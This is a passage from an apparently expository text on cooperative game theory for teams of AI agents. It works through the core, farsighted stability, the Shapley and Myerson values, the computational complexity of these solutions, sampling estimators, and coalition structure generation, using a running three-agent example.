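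Experiments with people give the theory partial support. Lu and Stancsics (2024) let three players, one of them a monopolist, bargain freely over who would work together and how to split the proceeds. Players with more bargaining power earned more, but only when there was a credible threat that a smaller coalition would form and exclude one of the two non-monopolists. This matches the direction of the nucleolus's prediction, but payoffs were much more equal than predicted. Many groups split the money equally, and players often appealed to fairness. In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) summarize one of their experimental results as "the weakest coalition is ignored". If people overlook weak coalitions, they act on only some of the inequalities that define the core.

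#### Would the group that leaves stay together?

The definition of the core allows any group to reject a division if it could earn more on its own, even if the group would then immediately fall apart. Ray (1989) proved in *Credible Coalitions and the Core* that the core stays the same if only credible groups can block a division. A group is credible if it can split its earnings in a way that no credible smaller group within it would reject.

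To prove this, suppose a group could improve on some division but is not credible. If it splits its earnings so that all its members do better, some credible smaller group within it would then leave to do better still. The members of that smaller group end up better off than under the original division, so they could have blocked that division themselves.

Ray's result covers only splits within the departing group, but its members might also make new deals with the agents they left behind. For example, if every pair can earn 90, A might leave B for a deal with C that gives A 50 and C 40. B could then offer C 45, and if C accepted, A would end up with nothing.

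#### Looking several moves ahead

In theories of *farsighted stability*, agents consider such later moves. John Harsanyi argued in 1974 that a group may accept a temporary loss because of what will follow. Suppose that in the original three-agent example, A and B are working together for 30 each and C is alone. A would prefer the nucleolus, which gives A 47.5, B 27.5 and C 15, but B would get less than it does now and refuses to switch. A can then leave, which reduces everyone to 0. From there, all three agents would gain by accepting the nucleolus.

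A division is farsightedly stable on its own if a chain of moves like this leads to it from every other outcome. Each group that moves must end up better off than it was just before its move. Ray and Vohra (2013) proved in *The Farsighted Stable Set* that every division in the interior of the core is farsightedly stable on its own. The interior consists of the divisions that give every smaller coalition strictly more than it could earn alone, so it includes the nucleolus of the example. These divisions therefore remain stable when agents are farsighted rather than shortsighted.

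Which divisions are stable depends on how much power a departing group has over the others. In Harsanyi's version, the group decides what outsiders receive, and no division in the interior of the core is stable. In Ray and Vohra's version, the group chooses only its own payments and unaffected coalitions stay as they were, so every division there is stable.

Farsighted stability also does not make the prediction more precise. After A leaves, B and C could propose 20 for A, 45 for B and 25 for C. This division is also in the interior of the core, and A would rather accept it than stay at 0. But A had 30 before it left, so leaving would have been a mistake. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2019) acknowledges that, in general, a group in the chain might do better with a different move, or another group might step in first. It gives conditions under which the stable set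 avoids these problems. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gives a counterexample to a key step in the proof and adds a condition that repairs it.

#### Can every group meet?

The core also assumes that any group can get together and make a deal. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure by Motty Perry and Philip Reny that comes close to this. At any time, anyone may propose a coalition that includes themselves and say how to divide its earnings. If all its members accept, they leave with their payments and the others continue bargaining. If the game and every smaller game within it have a non-empty core, the outcomes of one class of equilibria are exactly the core divisions.

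Software agents can exchange offers quickly enough to make such a procedure practical, but their platform may restrict who can talk to whom. If B and C can communicate only through A, they can't arrange to leave together, so the division no longer has to give the pair at least 20. A could then keep the entire 90, and no group that can form would have a reason to leave.

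## What share does each agent's contribution earn?

In the core of the three-agent example, A's payment can be anything from 10 to 70. The Shapley value gives A a single payment, based on what each agent adds to the others' earnings.

If each agent is paid the amount that the full group would lose without it, the payments generally add up to too much or too little, as Hart (1990) notes in *Advances in Value Theory*. Here A would get 70, B 50 and C 30, for a total of 150, but there is only 90 to share.

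### Averaging over the orders of joining

Suppose instead that the agents join the team one at a time, and each is paid the value it adds on arrival. The payments now always total 90, but they depend on the order. B gets 60 if it arrives just after A and nothing if it arrives first. Shapley averaged each agent's payment over all possible orders, counting each order equally.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
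|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley value is therefore 40 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. The nucleolus gives more to A (47.5) and less to B (27.5) and C (15).

The amount an agent adds to a coalition is its *marginal contribution*. It depends on who is already there and not on the order in which they came, so the general formula groups the orders together. For agent i in a game with n agents,

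φ_i(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. A arrives first in two of the six orders, just after B in one, just after C in one, and last in two. A's value is therefore (2/6 × 0) + (1/6 × 60) + (1/6 × 40) + (2/6 × 70) = 40.

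Ten agents can join a coalition in more than 3.6 million different orders, so for large groups, programs usually estimate each agent's average contribution from a random sample of orders. Researchers also use these averages to assign credit to agents that learn together.

### Four conditions that leave only one rule

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, since real teams often start work all at once. Shapley's main argument for it was that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or *axioms*:

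- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to what the grand coalition earns.
- *Symmetry*: two agents get the same share if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- *Null player*: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if each coalition's value in one game is the sum of its values in two others, each agent's share is also the sum of its shares in those two.

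Shapley's original list had only three axioms, according to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. His efficiency axiom also covered null players.

A job that pays 60 and needs both A and B shows why these conditions leave only one rule. C adds nothing, so it gets nothing. A and B are interchangeable, so they get 30 each. In the same way, if a job pays only when every agent in a certain group takes part, the conditions force an equal split among that group.

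Suppose there are three such jobs. One pays 60 and needs A and B, another pays 40 and needs A and C, and the last pays 20 and needs B and C. By additivity, A gets 30 + 20 = 50, B gets 30 + 10 = 40 and C gets 20 + 10 = 30. Each pair earns the same in this combined game as in the three-agent example, but all three together earn 120 instead of 90. The combined game is therefore the original example plus a job that pays 30 and needs all three agents. That job gives each agent 10, so in the original example A must get 40, B 30 and C 20.

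Any game can be built by adding and subtracting jobs like these, which is why the argument works in general.

### Paying only for what an agent adds

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend, and it is unnecessary. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with *strong monotonicity*. Strong monotonicity requires that if an agent adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as it does in another, its share in the first game must be at least as large. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this condition. Economists usually cite the 1985 journal version of the theorem.

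Strong monotonicity implies that an agent's share can depend only on its own marginal contributions. Suppose the price of untested programs falls, so that A and B together earn 20 instead of 60, and all three earn 50 instead of 90. C still adds 40 to A, 20 to B and 30 to the two of them. Its Shapley value therefore stays at 20, but its payment under the nucleolus rises from 15 to 22.5.

The nucleolus can also pay an agent less when the grand coalition earns more and every smaller coalition earns the same, as in an example by Nimrod Megiddo that Young cites. It would therefore be a poor way to reward a developer for improving an agent. The Shapley value never pays an agent less for becoming more useful to every group.

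Agents that bargain selfishly can arrive at the same division. Serrano describes a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen agent proposes a division to all the others. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing, in which case the rest continue without it.

In the simplest version, a rejected proposer always leaves. If A's proposal fails, B and C have 20 to bargain over. Whichever of them proposes next can keep all 20, because the other would earn nothing alone, so each expects 10 on average. A therefore offers them 10 each and keeps 70. By the same reasoning, B would offer the others 20 each and keep 50, and C would offer 30 each and keep 30. A is equally likely to receive 70, 20 or 30, which averages 40. B averages 30 and C averages 20.

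No pair can leave and make its own deal in this procedure. Perry and Reny's procedure lets any group do so, and bargaining there leads to the core instead. A platform that sets the rules of negotiation therefore has some influence over which division its agents reach.

### When a fair share is not a stable one

*Comparing the Core and Shapley Value in an Example*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a miniature UN Security Council with one member that has a veto and two that do not. Passing a resolution is worth 1 and requires the veto holder's vote and at least one other. A job that needed a planner and either of two identical coders would be the same game.

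The essential agent adds 1 unless it arrives first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each of the others adds 1 only when it arrives second, right after the essential agent. That happens in one of the six orders, so each gets 1/6.

The core gives everything to the planner, the essential agent, because either coder can replace the other, as with the two testers C and D. Under the Shapley value, the planner and either coder together receive 5/6, which is less than they could earn on their own, so they have a reason to leave. An operator who wants to pay Shapley shares has to bind the agents to the split before they can make side deals.

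Which division is more useful depends on its purpose. The core is a reasonable guess at what the planner would pay in an open market where the two coders undercut each other. But if one company owned all three agents and used the core to decide which to maintain, it would conclude that both coders were worthless, even though it would earn nothing without at least one of them.

#### Convex games

Fairness and stability are compatible in convex games, where an agent never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. In symbols, v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that the Shapley value of a convex game is the center of gravity of the core's corners, so it lies in the core.

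In a convex game, the Shapley value lies in the core because it is an average of divisions that are in the core, and any such average is in the core too. Each division corresponds to one order of joining and pays every agent what it adds to the agents who joined before it. Because the game is convex, a member of any coalition S adds at least as much to all the earlier arrivals as it would to only those from S. These latter amounts sum to v(S), so S receives at least v(S) and has no reason to leave.

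The three-agent example is not convex, because B adds 60 to A alone but only 50 to A and C together. Some rows in the table above are outside the core. In the order A, B, C, for instance, A and C receive 30 between them but could earn 40 on their own. The average of all six rows is in the core, and it gives each pair more than the pair could earn on its own. A and B receive 70 instead of 60, A and C receive 60 instead of 40, and B and C receive 50 instead of 20.

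*A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives an exact test for three agents, in which only the pair with the most to gain from cooperating needs to be checked. When single agents earn nothing, the Shapley value of a superadditive game is in the core if the best pair earns no more than the grand coalition's value minus a quarter of what the other two pairs earn in total. Here the limit is 90 − (40 + 20)/4 = 75, and A and B earn 60, so the Shapley value is in the core. Dehez and Pacini also calculated that if all values for the pairs are equally likely, 64% of superadditive three-agent games with a non-empty core pass the test, though only 30% are convex.

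Dividing earnings by Shapley value can give some members less than they could earn without the others. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) gives an example of three musicians who can earn 900 dollars as a trio. As duos, the first and second can earn 800 dollars, the first and third 600, and the second and third 400. Their Shapley values are 400, 300 and 200 dollars, the same proportions as for A, B and C. The first two would therefore receive 700 dollars together, 100 less than they could earn without the third.

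#### Voting power

The Shapley value also assigns shares when the core is empty. In the imaginary parliament of 101 members, the Liberals, Conservatives and Moderates each get a third of the billion dollars despite having different numbers of seats, because any two of them form a majority. The Greens get nothing. Small parties can do much better in other parliaments, such as Serrano's example of 100 members, in which two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each. The large parties get 0.3 of the total each and the small ones 0.1 each, ten times their share of the seats, because the large parties compete for their votes.

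The Banzhaf index, another common measure of voting power, gives equal weight to every coalition instead of every order in which agents could join. Applied to A, B and C, it would give shares of 42.5, 32.5 and 22.5. These add up to 97.5, which is 7.5 more than the three earn together.

### Agents that can cooperate only through links

If B and C can communicate only through A, the core allows A to keep all 90. In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*, Myerson adapted the Shapley value to such cases by treating the agents as points in a network and the channels between them as links.

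The *Myerson value* is the Shapley value of a modified game, in which each coalition is worth the sum of what its connected parts can earn. Without a link between B and C, v(BC) falls from 20 to v(B) + v(C) = 0. The other values stay the same, because every other group of two or more includes A, which is linked to both.

A now adds 90 instead of 70 when it joins last, which it does in a third of the orders, so its share rises by 20/3, from 40 to about 46.7. B's share falls from 30 to about 26.7 and C's from 20 to about 16.7. Being the hub is worth about 6.7 to A, far less than the gap of 50 between its Shapley value and the most it could get in the core.

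Myerson proved that this is the only rule under which each connected group shares exactly what it earns and each link is worth the same to the two agents it connects. B and C would each gain 3.3 from opening a channel between them. The link between A and B is worth 26.7 to each. Without it, B would be isolated and get nothing, while A and C would split 40 equally.

B and C both gain from a direct channel, so they will open one if they are allowed to and it costs each of them less than 3.3. *On the Stability of Cooperation Structures* shows that when agents choose their own links and receive the Myerson value, the network that links every pair of agents is stable in all superadditive games and in many others. A hub is therefore likely to keep its advantage only if links are expensive or someone, such as a platform operator, prevents the others from connecting.

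### Objections and replies

Serrano thinks additivity has less moral content than the other axioms and serves mainly to keep the mathematics simple. It isn't obvious why the fair division of one project should affect the fair division of another.

Hart's interpretation makes additivity more natural. Suppose the agents have bid for two contracts and will win exactly one of them, with equal chances. Before the result is known, each agent can expect the average of its shares in the two contracts, and additivity requires the rule to assign it that amount. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough for the axioms to hold for the game in question, the smaller games within it, and sums and differences of these, so they need not be applied to unrelated projects.

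Hart and Mas-Colell derive the same payments without assuming additivity or symmetry. They give each group of agents a single number, its *potential*, and pay each agent the amount by which the potential would fall if that agent left. The only requirement is that these payments add up to what the group earns. An empty group has potential 0, and so does each agent alone, because it earns nothing. The payments to A and B must total 60, so their potential is 30. The potential is 20 for A and C, and 10 for B and C. For all three agents it is 50, since (50 − 10) + (50 − 20) + (50 − 30) = 90. The payments to A, B and C are again 40, 30 and 20.

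These results answer the complaint about additivity fairly well, but they do less to answer objections to paying by marginal contribution at all. If C works all night on tests that add nothing to any team's earnings, C is a null player and gets nothing, regardless of how hard it worked or how much its owner needs the money.

#### Effort and need

Effort can count if it has a measurable cost. Suppose C spends 10 on processor time whenever it works with others. Subtracting this from the value of every group of two or more that includes C, and then refunding C the 10, raises C's payment from 20 to 23.3, so A and B together cover a third of the cost. Another option is to drop symmetry and give the agents unequal weights. In the breakdown into separate jobs, the agents needed for each job would share its value in proportion to their weights. If B's weight were twice that of the others, A, B and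 C would get 32.5, 38.3 and 19.2, but somebody would have to justify the weights.

The characteristic function doesn't account for need, and many people seem to think that even a null player should get something. De Clippel and Rozen asked impartial participants to divide money among three recipients who could earn nothing alone. On average, their choices fitted symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the null-player axiom. A mixture of 37% Shapley value and 63% equal split described the averages well. This mixture would give A, B and C 33.7, 30 and 26.3 respectively. The weights were about the same whether the recipients had earned their positions in a quiz or received them at random. In a version about the musicians, participants put about 1.5 times as much weight on the Shapley value.

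d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, tried a wider range of games, in which some players could earn money alone, and found that people broke additivity as well. Their participants divided gold among three characters in a video game. In two of the games the Shapley value was 30, 15 and 15. When the characters could earn 40, 10 and 10 alone, 14 of the 75 participants chose a division close to those numbers. When they could earn 15, 0 and 0 alone, only 3 did. People seem to treat what someone can earn alone as a claim in itself, so de Clippel and Rozen's mixture may work only where, as with A, B and C, nobody can earn anything alone.

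Economists have proposed rules that give weak players more. The *egalitarian Shapley values* mix the Shapley value with an equal split, a pattern that de Clippel and Rozen's data suggested. The *solidarity value* replaces an agent's own marginal contribution to a group with the average marginal contribution of all the group's members, and would give A, B and C 33.3, 30 and 26.7. Both keep additivity and give up the null-player axiom. No formula can settle the moral question of whether need should affect how humans and AI systems share what they make together.

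#### Who counts as a player

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a player. A, B and C all run on a company's servers. If that company counts as a player and no other company could replace it, no group earns anything without it. The company then gets 32.5 of the 90, leaving 25.8 for A, 19.2 for B and 12.5 for C. By the same argument, the electricity supplier or the people who wrote the agents' training data could also count as players.

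One reply is to list only the players who can still decide whether to take part. If the agents have already paid for the servers at a fixed price, the server company has nothing left to decide, and its fee is a cost. Competition also limits what extra players can claim. If there were a second, equally good server company, the two would share a total of 17. But someone still has to draw up the list before anyone can apply the formula, and an owner who can register one agent as several has a reason to manipulate the list.

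## How hard are these solutions to compute?

With three agents, finding the core means checking six inequalities, and the Shapley value averages over six orders of joining, so a person can work out both by hand. Thirty agents can form 2^30 − 1 coalitions, a little over a billion. If it takes one second to find out what each coalition can earn, perhaps because the team has to attempt a job, computing the full characteristic function takes 34 years.

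Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) pointed out that this standard means little when the input is a list of 2^n numbers, because even a program that works through every coalition can meet it. They therefore studied games with short descriptions.

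### Describing a game without listing every coalition

In an *induced subgraph game*, or graph game, the agents are points in a network and each link has a weight. A coalition earns the total weight of the links between its members. Deng and Papadimitriou give the example of cities that share the income from the highways between them. Describing a game with thirty agents takes at most 435 weights. But link weights can't represent values that depend on three agents at once, as in the three-agent example, where links of 60, 40 and 20 would give the full group 120 instead of 90.

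In a *weighted voting game*, each agent has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. Four seat counts and a quota of 51 are enough to describe the imaginary parliament of 101 members. Some voting systems need a combination of several such games. According to *A General Framework for Computing the Nucleolus Via Dynamic Programming* (2020), such a combination can model the European Union's system.

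*Skill-based games* list the skills each agent has and the skills each job needs. If a team takes one job at a time, it earns the price of the highest-paying job that its combined skills cover. The three-agent example needs three lines for the agents (A plans, B codes, C tests) and four for the jobs, and a second tester adds one more line. Three skills have only eight possible combinations, so even a game with a thousand agents needs at most eight values.

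*Marginal contribution nets*, which Ieong and Shoham (2005) introduced in *Marginal Contribution Nets*, can describe any game. A net is a list of rules, each with a pattern and a value. A coalition earns the sum of the values of all the rules whose patterns it matches. Four rules describe the three-agent example:

- A and B → 60
- A and C → 40
- B and C → 20
- A, B and C → −30

The full group matches all four rules and earns 60 + 40 + 20 − 30 = 90. The Shapley value is easy to compute because the agents in each rule share its value equally, as they did with the value of each separate job in the argument from the axioms. A, for example, gets 30 + 20 − 10 = 40.

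A pattern can also require that some agents be absent. To add D, the second tester who is just as good as C, three more rules are enough: "A and D without C → 40", "B and D without C → 20", and "A, B and D without C → −30". In general, if a rule worth w needs p agents present and q absent, the Shapley value gives each of the p agents

w / [p × C(p + q, q)]

and charges each of the q agents w / [q × C(p + q, p)], where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The rule "A and D without C → 40" therefore gives A and D 6.7 each and costs C 13.3. Adding up all seven rules gives 44.2 for A, 30.8 for B and 7.5 for each tester, who would get nothing in the core.

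No scheme can shorten the description of every game, because a game with n agents can have 2^n − 1 unrelated values. Even when the description is short, v can be hard to compute. Ieong and Shoham mention a scheme by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that lists only the coalitions that earn more than their parts could separately. To find the value of any other coalition, a program has to find the best way to divide it into groups, which is also a hard problem.

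### Which solutions are hard to find

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows of such a method. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions to any of those problems, and counting solutions is generally harder than finding one.

| Question | Graph game | Weighted voting game |
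|---|---|---|
| What is the Shapley value? | Easy | #P-hard |
| Is the core empty? | NP-hard, but easy if no link has a negative weight | Easy |
| What is the nucleolus? | Easy, because it equals the Shapley value | NP-hard, but manageable if the weights are small |

#### Graph games

In a graph game, the Shapley value splits each link's weight equally between the two agents it connects. A coalition then receives everything it could earn alone, plus half the total weight of its links to outsiders. It has a reason to leave only if the total weight of those links is negative. In that case, the coalition and the outsiders would earn more apart than together, so no division could satisfy both. Deng and Papadimitriou concluded that if a graph game has a core, the Shapley value is in it.

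Suppose B and C hinder each other, and the links are worth 60 for A and B, 40 for A and C, and −50 for B and C. C's links add up to −10, so all three agents earn 50 together, while A and B earn 60 without C. The core is therefore empty.

There are more than 500 million ways to separate 30 agents into two groups, and the links between the groups might have a negative total weight in any of them. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that detecting such a separation is NP-hard by showing that a method for doing so could also solve a known hard problem, dividing a network in two so that the links between the parts have a large total weight. If no link is negative, the core is never empty, and a division of the payoff is in the core exactly when the agents could reach it by splitting each link's weight, in any proportion, between the two agents it connects. A standard network-flow algorithm can check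 this quickly.

The older solutions can be even harder to compute. Testing whether a division belongs to the bargaining set is NP-hard in graph games. Deng and Papadimitriou warn that there may be no algorithm, however slow, that can always tell whether a game has a von Neumann and Morgenstern stable set.

#### Voting games

The core of a voting game is easy to compute because it depends only on whether some agent has a veto. The Shapley value is harder because it requires counting. Suppose an agent has weight 1, the others have a total weight of 100, and a majority wins. The agent changes the outcome only when it joins others whose weights add up to exactly 50. Calculating its Shapley value requires counting the groups with that total, and Deng and Papadimitriou showed that counting problems of this kind are #P-hard.

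These problems are hard only when the weights are very large numbers. For smaller weights, a program can build a table of how many coalitions of each size have each total weight, and calculate the Shapley value from it. *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (Elkind and Pasechnik, 2008) proposed a method for the nucleolus whose running time depends on the number of agents and the largest weight. *Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Voting Games in Pseudo-polynomial Time* (Pashkovich, 2018) gave another, which solves a series of linear programs. Such methods can handle weights as small as the seat counts in a parliament, but not weights with hundreds of digits.

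#### Marginal contribution nets

Computing the Shapley value from a marginal contribution net takes time proportional to the length of the rules. Questions about the core are hard, because they are already hard for graph games, and every graph game can be written as a net with two agents per rule. Ieong and Shoham found an algorithm for these questions that is fast if the network of agents' connections resembles a tree, with few loops. It works from the branches towards the trunk. At each junction, a few agents connect the finished part of the network to the rest. For each group of these agents, the algorithm records the smallest excess of any coalition that adds agents from the finished part, and it can then discard the other details of that part. The running time grows exponentially only with the *treewidth*, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. A large organization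 in which each agent works with a handful of others may therefore be easier to analyze than a small one in which everyone works with everyone else.

### Estimating the Shapley value from a sample

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, used Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, to work out how many random orders of joining a program has to sample for a good estimate. If an agent's contributions lie within a range of width r, the estimate will be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of orders m satisfies

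m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a range of 1, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 orders. The formula doesn't include the number of agents. It divides by the square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

The same orders can be used for every agent. For 95% confidence about all n agents at once, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 2n. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses the same argument. For 100 agents, this requires about 41,500 orders, or roughly 4 million coalition values out of more than 10^30.

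An error of 0.01 is too large if the shares are tiny. In a voting game with 1,000 equal agents, each share is 0.001, and estimating one to within a tenth of its value would take about 184 million orders by Hoeffding's formula. Maleki and colleagues give another formula, m ≥ σ²/(δε²), for when the variance σ² of the contributions is known. An agent in this game adds 1 in one order out of a thousand and 0 in the rest, so the variance is very small and about 2 million orders are enough.

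Sampling can also treat each position in the arrival order separately, which Maleki and colleagues call *stratified sampling*. In the three-agent example, A always adds 0 when it arrives first and 70 when it arrives last. Its contribution varies only when it arrives second, where it adds either 40 or 60, so all the samples can go to that position.

Sampling is much less useful for the core, because a single coalition can make a division unstable. Thirty agents can form about a billion coalitions. If only one of those would gain by leaving, a million random checks have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

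#### Better estimators

Most recent work on estimation comes from researchers who explain the predictions of machine-learning models. In their games, the players are a model's inputs, such as a borrower's income and age, and v(S) is the model's prediction from only the inputs in S. Each value requires running the model, so researchers look for methods that need fewer values.

One way to reduce sampling error is to fit a simpler function f to the values of v seen so far. If f has a suitable form, a program can calculate its Shapley value exactly. By additivity, the Shapley value of v is that of f plus that of the difference v − f, so sampling has to estimate only the difference. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) used decision trees for f. The error was up to 11 times lower than with sampling orders and up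 to 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method. The trees need plenty of data, though, and did worse than simpler methods when there were few samples. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which compared estimates with exact values for neural networks, found that the tree method's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, noticed that the Shapley value depends only on the difference between what each coalition earns and what the remaining players earn together. If C alone could earn 10 instead of 0, and A and B together could earn 70 instead of 60, the difference would still be 60 and the Shapley value would still be 40, 30 and 20. Their method, OddSHAP, evaluates each coalition together with its complement and fits only the part of v that affects the Shapley value. They compared it with ten other estimators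 on games with 14 to 101 players, using about 100 evaluations per player. Its average rank was 1.50, against 2.62 for the tree method and 5.62 for sampling orders.

These methods fix how they pick coalitions before any results come in. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each pair of coalitions by how much it should reduce the remaining uncertainty. Averaged over 14 games with up to 111 players, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every limit from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. The calculations for one run of the team's earlier method, *ShaplEIG* (2026), could take 23 hours, and ShapleyOG is 233 to 1,634 times faster. OddSHAP is still better when an evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG is better when it takes a tenth of a second or more.

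Evaluating a team of AI agents could mean running it on a job for several minutes, so choosing coalitions carefully should be well worth the extra calculation. But a team of language-model agents may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so each coalition might need several runs, which these tests did not require.

### Does difficulty protect against manipulation?

Deng and Papadimitriou regard computational difficulty as a defect, since a standard of fairness is hardly fair if applying it takes a supercomputer. Difficulty might also have an advantage, because an agent that can't work out whether it would gain by posing as two agents, or by leaving with a particular group, may not try.

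NP-hardness provides little protection of this kind, because it means only that some cases are hard, whereas encryption needs almost every randomly generated case to be hard. The hard cases in the proofs are often artificial, such as voting games with enormous weights. Twenty agents can form only about a million coalitions, and a laptop can go through them all if it has their values.

A manipulator usually needs only an estimate of its share. If posing as two agents would raise that share from 0.10 to 0.15, estimates within 0.01 would reveal the gain. *Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) proved that no method can do much better than sampling in every game where coalitions either win or lose, so very small gains may go undetected. In the paper's simulations of voting games, however, sampling was typically much more accurate than the theory guarantees.

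For the core, computational difficulty may even favor the agents that want to leave. They need to find only one coalition that could earn more on its own, and they can check a proposed one by adding up its members' current payoffs. A platform operator that wants to promise stability has to rule out every such coalition.

An operator that pays Shapley shares must be able to calculate them, so an agent with the same data can do the same calculation for itself and for any false identities it is considering. Manipulation is much harder for an agent that doesn't know what the other coalitions can earn, so keeping those values private may deter manipulation more than the difficulty of the calculation does.

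## How do agents sort themselves into groups?

In the three-agent example, A, B and C earn the most when they all work together. But suppose coordinating three agents takes so many messages and corrections that v(ABC) falls from 90 to 55, while every smaller group earns the same as before. The best coalition structure then pairs A with B and leaves C alone, earning 60 in total.

This change also affects the division. Airiau's *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games* describes a version of the core for such cases, in which each coalition shares out only what it has earned. C gets 0, so A needs at least the 40 that A and C could earn together, and B needs at least the 20 that B and C could earn together. A and B have exactly 60 to share, so the only stable division gives 40 to A and 20 to B.

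If all three stayed together, A and B would have a reason to leave no matter how the 55 was split. Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues point out in *Coalition Structure Generation* that, in general, a division can be in the core only if the agents have formed a structure with the highest possible total value. Finding such a structure is called *coalition structure generation*.

### Searching for the best structure

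The number of coalition structures grows from 5 for three agents to 115,975 for 10 agents and about 5 × 10^13 for 20. A computer that checked a million structures per second would take more than a year and a half to check all those for 20 agents.

*Dynamic programming* avoids most of this work by solving the problem for small groups first and reusing the answers. If the best structure for a group contains several coalitions, it can be cut into two parts, and each part must be the best structure for its own agents. Otherwise, a better arrangement of one part would raise the total. Let f(S) be the most that the members of S can earn, whether they stay together or split up. Then

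f(S) = max { v(S), max [f(S′) + f(S″)] },

where the inner maximum covers every way of splitting S into two groups, S′ and S″. For A, B and C, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Each agent earns nothing alone, so f(A) = f(B) = f(C) = 0.
2. Each pair earns more together than apart, so f(AB) = 60, f(AC) = 40 and f(BC) = 20.
3. All three earn 55 together. Splitting off C gives f(AB) + f(C) = 60, and the other two splits give 40 and 20. The best total is therefore 60.

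Larger groups may need several splits. In an example from Rahwan and colleagues, four agents earn 140 together. The program first splits them into two pairs. One pair earns 80 together and 70 apart, so it stays together. The other earns 50 together and 70 apart, so the program splits it again, bringing the total for all four agents to 150.

The method makes about 3^n/2 comparisons for n agents. The base is 3 because each agent can be in the first part of a split, in the second part, or outside the group being split. For 20 agents, that is about 1.7 billion comparisons, while the number of possible structures is roughly 30,000 times larger. Many sequences of splits lead to the same structure, so a refined version skips the redundant ones and saves about two thirds of the work.

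An older method needs only about 2^n steps, but they involve numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits. Rahwan and colleagues report that it would take several months for 15 agents, while the refined version of dynamic programming takes a hundredth of a second. *Truly Sub-3^n Min-Sum Subset Convolution and Join Ordering* (Stoian, 2026) uses a recent breakthrough in matrix calculations to find all the best two-way splits in about 2.9987^n steps on average, and large values slow it down less than they slow the older method. The paper applies the result to database queries, but the formula for f has the same form, so the bound also applies to coalitions. For 20 agents, the saving would be less than 1%, and the extra work that the bound leaves out would easily cancel it.

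#### Stopping before the end

Dynamic programming gives no answer until it finishes. Sandholm and colleagues proved that a program can guarantee something about the best structure it has found so far once it has checked the grand coalition and every split of the n agents into two groups. If no coalition has a negative value, the best of these structures earns at least 1/n of the maximum.

Every coalition appears in at least one of the checked structures, so the best of these structures is worth at least as much as the most valuable coalition. The optimal structure contains at most n coalitions, each worth no more than that, so the best checked structure is worth at least 1/n of the optimum. A search that leaves out a coalition gives no such guarantee, because that coalition might be worth more than all the others combined.

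For 20 agents, the program has to check 524,288 structures to guarantee finding one worth at least 5% of the maximum. Checking one more, in which every agent works alone, raises the guarantee to 10%. Better guarantees take much longer. With nine agents, guaranteeing half the maximum requires checking about 10,000 of the 21,147 possible structures, or about 2,000 with a later method by Rahwan and colleagues.

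These guarantees are very conservative because they hold whatever the coalitions are worth. A program can do better by using the actual values. One algorithm sorts the structures into types by the sizes of their coalitions and calculates an upper limit on what each type can earn. In the example, a pair plus a single agent can earn at most 60 + 0 = 60, three agents together earn 55, and three alone earn 0. Once the program has found the structure that earns 60, it can discard the other types without searching them. Hybrid algorithms run this search alongside dynamic programming, so that each can use the other's partial results. According to Rahwan and colleagues, the fastest hybrid took seconds for 30 agents with randomly generated values but was unlikely to handle 40.

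#### How many agents can programs handle now?

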